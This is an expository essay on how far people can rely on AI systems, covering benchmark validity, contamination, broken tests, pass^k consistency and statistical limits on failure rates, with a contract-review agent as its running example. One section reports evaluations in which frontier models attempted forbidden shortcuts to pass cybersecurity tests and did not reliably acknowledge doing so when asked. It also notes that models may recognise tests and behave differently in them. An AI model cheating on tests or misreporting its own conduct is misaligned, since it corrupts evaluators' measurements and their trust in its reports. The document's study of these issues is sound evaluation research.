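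Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and makes clear that the view requires more than a track record. Reliability is a tendency to produce true results over an appropriate range of cases, and the evidence for it includes how well the system fits existing scientific knowledge and whether it holds up to other researchers' scrutiny. Durán's main example is a neural network from 2016 that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" and was right, by Durán's account, about 95% of the time. When its makers retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still argues that no one could be justified in believing its verdicts, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances that the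 network does not take into account.

Durán adds that looking inside the network would not have helped. Its makers could have learned exactly which facial measurements produced each verdict and still have had no reason to believe that the person was a criminal. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that inspecting a system's internals is enough to justify its output, but it is less effective against Duede. Critics could dismiss the network because they knew that it judged by faces and that faces are a poor guide to crime, so they already understood something about how it worked. A firm that knows only that its agent reads contracts has much less basis for judging the agent's output.

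Both sides can also cite IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, in their support. Durán describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgment. Durán explains this by suggesting that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. A critic can answer that the American results did not show where the system would stop being reliable. A reliabilist can reply that doctors should test the system in each new place, which they can do without understanding how it works internally.

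That last answer seems right to me as far as it goes, but it concedes something.

A model's track record is good evidence only for the kinds of case that someone has tried. Recent arguments for relying on reliable systems are therefore modest. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) holds that reliability gives a person "defeasible reasons", which new evidence can overturn, to use a system's outputs when acting and deliberating further.

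Humphreys has raised a different objection, that a single egregious error, even a very rare one, can be enough to stop calling an algorithm reliable, however good its average. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* defends computational reliabilism against this objection. A rare error hardly changes p, but if it is serious enough it raises C. If the loss were 500,000 dollars instead of 5,000, the firm's threshold would be 99.98%. Someone can therefore accept that an algorithm is reliable and still refuse to use it unchecked. A bizarre error may also be a sign that the system is not doing the task the way its users assumed, which would cast doubt on p as well, at least for cases unlike those in the record.

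Ferrario and Loi argue that tools that explain a model's output mainly help users spot suspicious answers. This can make the user and the AI more reliable as a pair, but it does not make the AI itself more reliable. Patients may then have good reason to trust a doctor who works with an AI, partly because the doctor does not trust the AI completely.

The reliabilists are right about the firm's ordinary cases. If the agent has been right on 99% of a large random sample of the firm's typed contracts, and neither the agent nor the contracts have changed, the managers have good reason to accept its report on the next one. They do not need to know how it works, any more than they need to know how their accounting software works. Duede's argument applies when something is new. If the firm buys a foreign company whose contracts follow another legal tradition, the 99% is little evidence of how the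 agent will do on them, even if they are typed. The managers would have to treat p as unknown until someone tests the agent on those contracts. Partly understanding the model would help here, and the managers could gain some understanding without access to its inner workings by altering contracts and seeing whether the verdict changes, as in Harding and Sharadin's test.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

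Some philosophers hold that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it in the full moral sense. The distinction goes back to Annette Baier, who in 1986 used "reliance" for the attitude people have to inanimate objects, such as a stool they expect to hold their weight. People may feel betrayed by a friend who breaks a promise but not by a stool that collapses, though they might feel betrayed by the carpenter who made it.

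Jacovi and colleagues accept that AI models have no real intent, but they keep the word "trust" for AI because people attribute intentions to the models. Ferrario and Loi define trust, without any moral element, as relying on something with little or no monitoring. By that definition, people can trust machines, though sometimes they should not.

The choice of word doesn't change the threshold, since p, B and C are the same either way, but it does affect whom the firm can hold responsible. If the vendor replaces the model without notice, the vendor may have broken a promise, but the agent has not, because it never made one. Jacovi and colleagues chose the term "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. The managers can make that obligation a legal one by requiring the vendor, before they rely on the agent, to state in the purchase agreement which version it is supplying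 and for which kinds of contract, and to give notice before changing it.

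## Whether a test measures the capability it is said to measure

The firm's managers need a value for p to use the threshold, and they would normally take one from a test. That test may have measured something other than what they need to know. Psychologists have long dealt with this problem because they cannot observe qualities like intelligence or anxiety directly and have to infer them from people's answers. They call such a quality a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that its scores support conclusions about the construct.

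A score can be correct even when the test has low construct validity, meaning that it is a poor measure of the capability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model with a high score may have solved these questions, but the score is weak evidence that it can handle large numbers.

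### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three influential accounts and asks which suits language models.

The simplest account of validity is Denny Borsboom's causal one. Borsboom holds that a test is valid if the quality it measures exists and differences in that quality cause differences in scores. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the mercury expand. The account's great strength is that it excludes mere correlations. Shoe size predicts reading scores among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it isn't a valid measure of reading ability because reading better doesn't make a child's feet grow.

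The causal account is hard to apply to language models because nobody knows what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, rather than just behave in ways that resemble reasoning. Researchers who study the insides of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but much less for anything as broad as reasoning. A strict follower of Borsboom could conclude from this that people should stop claiming to measure reasoning in models. Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. This reply depends on the words helping with prediction, which someone would have to show for each benchmark.

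Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane developed the inferential account, in which the question is whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. A model's result on a bar exam may be good evidence that it can answer exam questions but poor evidence that it can advise a client. This approach suits anyone who has a decision to make, and it avoids the question of whether the capability exists inside the model.

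Critics object that the inferential account is too broad. Messick counted even the ethical consequences of using a test as part of its validity, which makes it hard to say when anyone has established validity. Freiesleben mainly objects that the account gives researchers little help in deciding what "reasoning" means, which they must do before they can check whether a test covers it. Kane concedes that conclusions about abstract constructs typically need the kind of theory that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955.

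Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its expected relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour, which together form a "nomological network". In one well-supported theory of human abilities, for example, reasoning includes narrower tasks such as continuing a number sequence or planning several steps ahead. People who reason well also tend to have good working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Scores on a valid test of reasoning should therefore rise with scores on working memory and show no relation to qualities that the theory treats as separate, such as emotional intelligence.

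Freiesleben defends this nomological account for language models. To measure reasoning, researchers would write down the network before building any test, design a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check whether the scores of many models correlate as the network predicts. They would not have to believe that reasoning exists inside a model. Testing the same models on many constructs would also be easier than testing the same people on many constructs, which psychologists struggle to do.

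Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Also, the best available networks describe people. Some studies have found models that do extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. Either the benchmarks are poor or the human theory does not fit models, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. That is sensible while benchmarks are so rough, but a researcher who always blamed the benchmark would never find out if models' abilities are organised differently from people's.

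The three accounts can work together, and which one matters most depends on the claim. A vendor who advertises "legal reasoning" needs a theory of what legal reasoning is and how it relates to other abilities. The firm only wants to know whether an agent finds missing clauses, which a lawyer can check by reading the contracts, so the inferential account covers most of what its managers need.

### From a score to a claim

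In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) turn the inferential approach into a procedure for AI. They quote Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is a fairly small step to conclude that it can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, but a much larger one to conclude that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because expert reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability. The Olympiad score is still good evidence for the smaller claim, even though it cannot support the larger one.

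To check a claim, Salaudeen and colleagues first identify its object, which is what the claim is about. The object may be a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, or a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. They then state the claim explicitly and ask whether the test measured that object. If it measured something else, the claim depends on one or more inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

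The evidence a claim needs depends on the inference behind it. Every claim needs evidence that the test covers the relevant range of tasks and that its results hold in the setting where people will rely on them. If the claim is about a different criterion from the one tested, the most important evidence is that test scores predict results on the other criterion. If the inference relies on a construct, someone must also show that the test measures it, by checking the kind of correlations Cronbach and Meehl described.

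The claim is that the agent, in the configuration the firm would buy, finds at least 95% of the missing standard clauses in the firm's own contracts. The object of the claim is the share of missing clauses found, which is a criterion because a lawyer could count them. Suppose the vendor's evidence is a benchmark of typed contracts in which the agent found 190 of 200 missing clauses. Getting from that score to the claim takes four inferences.

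| Inference | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The 190 clauses counted as found really were missing, and the agent named the right ones | A lawyer's check of the answer key and of some of the agent's reports |
| The agent finds about 95% of missing clauses in other contracts like these | A large and fairly chosen set of contracts that were not in the model's training data |
| It finds about as many in the firm's contracts | A comparison of the agent's reports with a lawyer's reading of the firm's own files |
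| It will keep doing so after the firm installs it | The same version, settings and text-recognition tool, and notice of any change |

The third inference is the weakest. The vendor could support the others with its own records and promises, but it has never seen the firm's files. Those files include amendments, which can delete clauses from the original contract. An agent that looked only at the original would wrongly call such a contract complete. If the benchmark has no amendments, its score does not measure this error, however many contracts the vendor tested.

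The scanned files add to the uncertainty. Suppose they account for half of the firm's missing clauses, and the agent finds 60% of those and 95% of the ones in typed files. It would then find 77.5% overall, even though the vendor made no mistake in its test.

The firm can avoid most of this problem by directly measuring what the claim is about. A lawyer would read a random sample of the firm's contracts, and the managers would compare the lawyer's list of missing clauses with the agent's. How far they could trust the result would still depend on the sample size.

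A vendor might instead argue that the agent will find missing clauses because its underlying model passed a bar exam and so is capable of legal reasoning. This argument is harder to defend because it relies on a construct, legal reasoning, to connect the exam to the job. The exam would have to measure legal reasoning, and legal reasoning would have to be what the job requires. The second condition is doubtful, because finding an omission in a 90-page scan may depend more on reading every page than on reasoning well about the law.

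### How benchmark designers defend their tests

Bean and colleagues studied how much evidence benchmark designers provide that their benchmarks are valid. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model then screened out papers that did not fit the review's criteria. Finally, 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445.

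One reviewer read each paper and answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was for, which tasks it used, how it scored answers and what its authors concluded. A second reviewer converted those answers into a fixed list of options that the team could count. The team had 46 of the papers reviewed twice to check consistency. Agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a difference of a few points between the resulting percentages means little.

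Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. The review ends with eight recommendations.

| Recommendation | Finding or reason behind it |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 21.8% of papers gave no definition, and 47.8% of the definitions given were contested |
| Measure that and nothing else | 21.1% of benchmarks required some answers in a structured format, which can be difficult in itself |
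| Choose representative tasks | 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain, and another 27.0% did so in part |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks |
| Prepare for contamination | Questions can leak into training data even when developers act in good faith |
| Use statistics to compare models | Only 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or ran statistical tests |
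| Analyse the errors | Errors can show whether models lack the skill or fail for an unrelated reason |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | 46.6% presented no evidence for it |

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. These may be the most important figures for a buyer, because they concern the weakest inference in the contract case.

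The review measures what designers reported, and a benchmark may be better or worse than its written defence suggests. It also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues also assess in detail GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of primary-school arithmetic word problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, partly because its designers say the problems also require reading comprehension.

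### Separating capability from model size

Even a carefully built benchmark produces a score that reflects more than capability. Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), tries to separate a model's capabilities from its size, counted in parameters, and from measurement error. Larger models tend to do better on many different tests. If the models that are good at arithmetic are also good at spotting sarcasm, an analyst might infer a single general ability behind both, when the pattern may only reflect differences in size.

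Psychologists would normally use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors that could explain the correlations among many scores. It allows each test its own error, but it takes no account of model size. Computer scientists have a method of their own, observational scaling laws, which condenses many scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict results on other tasks. It has no separate term for measurement error, so the quirks of individual tests end up in the capability estimates. Kearns combines the two approaches. For a model j with nⱼ parameters,

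> capabilitiesⱼ = w · log(nⱼ) + εⱼ
>
> scoresⱼ = L · capabilitiesⱼ + eⱼ

Here w is how strongly each capability grows with size, and ε is the part of a model's capabilities that size does not explain. L is how much each test depends on each capability, and e is the error specific to each test. Kearns also transforms the scores to follow an S-shaped curve, which starts at the level of random guessing and flattens near full marks.

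Both of Kearns's experiments use results from 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. In one experiment, ordinary factor analysis found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared, while the three largest factors in Kearns's model accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for model size.

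The numbers support this less clearly than the thesis suggests. A version with the S-shaped curve but without model size produced almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Including size improved two standard measures that balance fit against complexity, but slightly worsened measures of fit alone. Larger models may also really have more general ability, in which case a factor that tracks size need not be an illusion.

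In the other experiment, Kearns estimated capabilities from 18 groups of questions and used them to predict results on the nineteenth, repeating this for each group. The average squared error was 1.156 with Kearns's method and 1.473 with observational scaling laws. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single group of puzzles. Kearns gives good reasons to allow for size and measurement error, but whether doing so improves predictions of new results remains unproven.

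### What makes scores misleading

When a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data, the test can end up measuring memory instead of skill. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have had only their initial training, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving no credit for the leaked questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. Models that other developers build on these base models can inherit the problem, even if those developers never saw the test.

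Leaked information can also help a model that isn't simply reciting an answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned that benchmark. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. In one case, a solution could pass only if it used a setting with a particular name, which the problem did not ask for. The model's written reasoning contained information about the setting from the software's release history.

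Some benchmarks have wrong reference answers. Coding tests usually use automatic checks instead of an answer key, and these checks can reject correct solutions. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to examine 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because an earlier model had not solved them consistently. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. The most common fault was that the checks required a specific detail, such as a particular function name, that was not in the problem description.

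That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no fair solution could pass them, a model could legitimately score at most about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%, so real progress could raise it by only about three points.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken too. By the lower of OpenAI's two counts, 200 of the 731 public tasks were faulty, which leaves 531 sound. The best score at the time was 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so at least 56 of that model's passes must have been on faulty tasks.

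A model can pass some faulty tasks without having the skill that the benchmark is supposed to test. In 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, the fault that reviewing engineers chose most often was lenient checks, which could let an incomplete fix pass. OpenAI's more automated review found this fault in 4.1% of tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied existing solutions from the projects' records.

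The rule for scoring an answer can also change the result a great deal. Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026), in *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure*, studied a set of financial tasks in which a program searches each output for one of the permitted answers. They compared two rules in actual use. When an output contains more than one permitted answer, one rule takes whichever comes first in the benchmark's list, and the other takes whichever comes first in the output. If the list is "positive, neutral, negative" and a model writes that the news is "negative rather than positive", the first rule records "positive" and the second records "negative".

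The two rules gave accuracies that differed by up to 42 percentage points on identical outputs. On a task about the tone of financial news, four of seven models scored worse under one rule, and better under the other, than a program that always gives the most common answer. The models were all fairly small, and stronger ones might give answers that are easier to read. But Cao and colleagues found no leaderboard for these tasks that lists the rule used.

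Models sometimes obtain a score by breaking the rules of a test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. The term does not imply intent to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it analysed attempted to cheat in tests of cybersecurity skills. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates for the five models, each with 475 runs, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

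These figures count attempts, and AISI says they are lower bounds because its monitoring may have missed some. More capable models did not attempt to cheat more often. AISI's staff also review the records of its published capability tests by hand, and to the best of their knowledge no model has raised its reported result by cheating. Asking the models is a poor substitute for this review, because when AISI questioned them afterwards, they did not reliably acknowledge the attempts and described the attempts as wrong less than half the time.

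A test by METR (2026) shows how much cheating can affect a result. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Even its usual method can understate what a model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

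A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than it does in ordinary use, so even a score achieved without cheating may not predict how it will perform outside the test.

### What imperfect tests can still show

A buyer choosing between two products mainly needs to know which is better, and a flawed test can often show this. If a faulty answer key lowers every model's score by about ten points, their order stays the same. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites earlier research finding that contamination can inflate scores without reordering a leaderboard. A flaw can change the order if it affects some models more than others, as the leaked questions did in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. In Jo and Wilson's experiments, rewording the questions reversed the order of some models.

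There is also evidence that scores on some tasks predict scores on others. Salaudeen and colleagues point to earlier studies in which training methods that improved results on several benchmarks also tended to improve results on new tasks. In Kearns's more recent data on the 4,395 models, the average rank correlation between two groups of puzzles was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. After Kearns accounted for model size, the correlation was still 0.48.

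The prediction experiment supports the same conclusion. Predicting a model's results from its size alone gave an average squared error of 3.561, more than twice the error of either method that used the model's scores on other puzzles. Those scores therefore contained useful information that size did not.

The strength of this relationship varied a lot. The correlation was 0.93 between two groups of puzzles that both involved recalling details from a list, but only 0.11 between a group about sports and a group about working out who is lying. All the questions were multiple choice and came from the same collection. Kearns's results are therefore good evidence that scores on some puzzles predict scores on others, but they don't show how well puzzle scores predict performance at work.

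A benchmark's usefulness also changes with age. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once models do very well on a benchmark or have seen much of it, most of the remaining information comes from the few questions that are still hard and have not leaked. An overall score can hide this because it gives those questions no more weight than the ones every leading model now answers correctly.

Several imperfect tests together can support a conclusion that none of them could support alone. Although METR could not obtain a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research work. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The scores came from OpenAI, which had a stake in the results, but a judgment this rough does not require every score to be exact.

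Similarly, if twenty vendors offered contract-review agents, the firm's managers could use a public benchmark to choose three to try. They could not use it to determine whether any of the three was above the 98% needed for unchecked use, because a test can rank the agents correctly even if each score is off by several points. They would need the lawyer's count of missing clauses in the firm's own files to determine that.

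## How much testing a reliability claim needs

When the managers compare the agent's reports with a lawyer's reading, how much they learn depends on how many contracts the lawyer reads and what the managers want to conclude. They need far more evidence to show that the agent nearly always gets contracts right than to show that it can get them right.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

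A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Testers therefore often run each task several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes, pass^k is p^k.

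Testers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from n runs, of which c succeeded. They consider every possible group of k runs and work out what share of the groups contain at least one success, or nothing but successes:

> pass@k = 1 − W(n − c, k) / W(n, k)
>
> pass^k = W(c, k) / W(n, k)

W(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, or zero when k is larger than n. Suppose an agent reviews the same contract six times and gets it right five times. A vendor could truthfully report any of three numbers. Pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and every group contains a success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 groups leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 33%.

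Pass@k is useful when someone can easily recognise a success. A programmer with a good automatic test can let an agent try four times and keep whichever version passes. But if the firm ran its agent four times on a contract, it would have four reports and no way to tell which was right without doing the review itself, so it needs an agent that succeeds every time.

The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a long job. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete a 20-step job only 36% of the time, if the steps succeed or fail independently and the agent cannot repair a mistake.

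An average over many tasks can hide this problem. If one agent always solves half of the tasks in a test and never solves the rest, and another solves each task half the time, both score 50% on single attempts. But the first has a pass^4 of 50%, and the second about 6%. The first agent's user can also learn which tasks to give it.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.60% in all 20 runs (its pass^20). Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts but second on pass^20, so the usual single-attempt ranking would have misled a buyer who wanted consistency.

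Even these pass^20 figures are somewhat too high, because the paper raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, which overstates pass^k on average. GPT-5.2's reported pass^20 is 11.75%, but it succeeded on all 20 runs for only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%. In the smaller experiment in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 passed every time. The average score hardly changed between the original run and the repeats, because tasks that got worse offset tasks that got better.

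### Humanity's First Exam

Business tasks are often hard, so inconsistency on them is not very surprising. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether leading models are consistent on easy tasks. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind, has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original prompt and three variants that need the same skill. In one prompt, the model is shown a picture and has to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them.

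The team ran 18 models six times on every prompt. Their main measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model succeeds on all 16 runs when it tries each of the four prompts in a family four times.

| Model | Single tries | All four runs of one prompt | All sixteen runs of a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
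| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models got 96 to 98% of single tries right but averaged 85.8% on all sixteen. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on families.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures had been random, its 97.8% success rate would have produced sixteen successes in a row only 70% of the time. It did much better because it mostly failed the same few prompts on every run. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the other half from prompts it failed only some of the time. A user who knows about a consistent failure can plan around it, as in Jacovi and colleagues' example of a loan officer whose errors are predictable.

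About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Longer reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors involving symbols and text. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. The firm therefore has reason to test its scanned contracts separately, although reading a scan differs from counting objects.

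None of these figures measures how often models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it during development, and they selected the variants in a similar way. Sixteen of the 18 models were released after this selection, but they still faced prompts that the team had chosen because earlier models failed on them.

People also made mistakes on these tasks. Four people tried each original prompt once, without tools, and got 90.8% right, even after the team had removed every family whose original prompt fewer than three of the four had solved. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated runs. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, and the errors were independent, they would get sixteen in a row right only 21% of the time. The benchmark is good evidence that a model can score high on single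 tries and still be inconsistent, but it can't show how often a model will fail on a customer's typical request.

### How precise a score is

A score from a limited number of questions is an estimate, and another set of questions from the same source would give a slightly different one. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. For a share p of n independent questions, it is

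> standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the score. The vendor's agent found 190 of 200 missing clauses, which gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points and a range of roughly 92 to 98%. If a competitor's agent found 186 of 200 other clauses, the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Testing both agents on the same contracts makes the comparison more precise, because neither gets an easier set.

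The formula gives too small an error if questions tend to succeed or fail together. This happens when several questions concern the same document, or when a tester counts repeated runs of one question as separate questions. A clustered standard error allows for it by treating each group as a unit:

> clustered standard error = (1/n) √(sum over groups of (the group's total deviation from the average score)²)

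If the questions come in groups of ten, and the model always gets either all or none of a group right, the clustered error is √10, or about 3.2, times the simple one. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, credits Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the method's use in AI testing and cites its finding that properly clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the ones testers typically report.

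*Humanity's First Exam* shows a difference of about this size. GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% comes from 3,264 runs. The simple formula, which treats all the runs as independent, would put the margin at about 0.5 points either way. Kelly and colleagues instead resampled whole families and report a margin of 1.5 points. Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark designers report no margin.

### When a test finds no failures

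The formula for the standard error doesn't work when a system makes no mistakes, because it gives zero whether the system passed five tests or 5,000. A different calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

Let f be the true failure rate. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − f)^n = 0.05
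>
> f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above the limit, a record of that length would be free of failures less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on what else people know about the system, so it may not be 95%.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
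|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 152 | 1.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The firm's threshold for unchecked use is 98.04% reliability, which means a failure rate below 1.96%. To show that the model meets it, the managers need 152 reviews with no failures. A vendor who claims a failure rate below one in a thousand needs 2,995.

Each review takes about 100 dollars of staff time, so the firm's test would cost 15,200 dollars, about as much as three overlooked clauses. If B is the saving from a correct review and C is the cost of a failure, the firm can tolerate a failure rate of B/(B + C), so it needs about 3(B + C)/B clean reviews. If each review costs B, the whole test costs about 3(B + C), which is roughly the cost of three failures when C is much larger than B. For a failure that would cost 500,000 dollars, the firm would need 14,981 clean reviews, at a cost of about 1.5 million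 dollars. Testing for rarer and more expensive failures quickly stops being worthwhile for a single buyer.

A good agent can also fail this test. One that is right on 99% of contracts would be worth using unchecked, but would get through 152 reviews without a mistake only 22% of the time. If the managers allowed one failure, they would need 241 reviews, and the 99% agent would pass 30% of the time. They would need roughly a thousand reviews to give it a good chance of passing while still excluding agents below the threshold. They should choose the number of reviews and permitted failures in advance, because adding contracts until the result looks good would make the limit meaningless.

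### What the limit assumes

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same mix of cases as future use, and that the system stays the same. It also assumes that the lawyer notices every error.

Contracts are often not independent, because firms write many of them from templates. Suppose the 152 contracts come from 19 templates, eight from each, and the agent always gets all the contracts from one template right or all of them wrong. The managers then have only 19 tests, and the upper limit is 14.6% instead of 1.95%. With weaker dependence, statisticians often estimate the effective number of tests as

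> n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within their families of four for the top 12 models, so their 544 prompts carry about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones.

A hundred runs on one contract show how much the agent's results vary on that contract, but not how well it would do on others. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation between runs, differences between tasks and the uncertainty of the final estimate.

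A correct limit on an agent's error rate can stop applying when the mix of cases changes. Suppose eight of the 152 contracts lacked a clause and the agent reported all eight. Even so, the agent could overlook 31% of missing clauses. That hardly matters while few contracts lack a clause. But if the firm buys a company and half of that company's contracts lack one, the agent could be wrong on about 16% of the company's contracts and still be consistent with the test result. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that conventional software is also reliable only in a particular environment, and that nobody can currently use results from one environment to predict its reliability in another.

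Testing one model version does not establish how reliable the next one is. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair to a program can make it worse by any amount, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time. A buyer of AI may not control when the model changes. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent its traffic to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues could run their final tests, so they had to leave the older model out. A firm with 152 clean reviews from the old version would have had none from the new one. The old record might still be weak evidence, since developers usually try to improve their models, but the 1.95% limit would no longer apply.

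### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a contract-review agent. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a common requirement that systems on passenger aircraft fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours of operation. A system that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

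They ask what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under standard assumptions, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. For even odds that it will run a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it do so, which would take about 114,000 years.

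An observer with strong reasons to expect reliability could rely on less testing, but the test would then add little to what they already believed. For example, suppose someone tests a program for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. They must essentially have believed this before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini consider whether other evidence could make up for insufficient testing. If a development method has produced n successful products out of n, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far too low. Engineers can also have several teams write the same program and compare the outputs, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. AI models from different companies show a similar pattern. On one prompt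 in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed, although they did well on the other three prompts in its family.

In the same year, NASA's Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They argued that statistical methods would need exorbitant amounts of testing for life-critical software, even if it were designed to tolerate faults.

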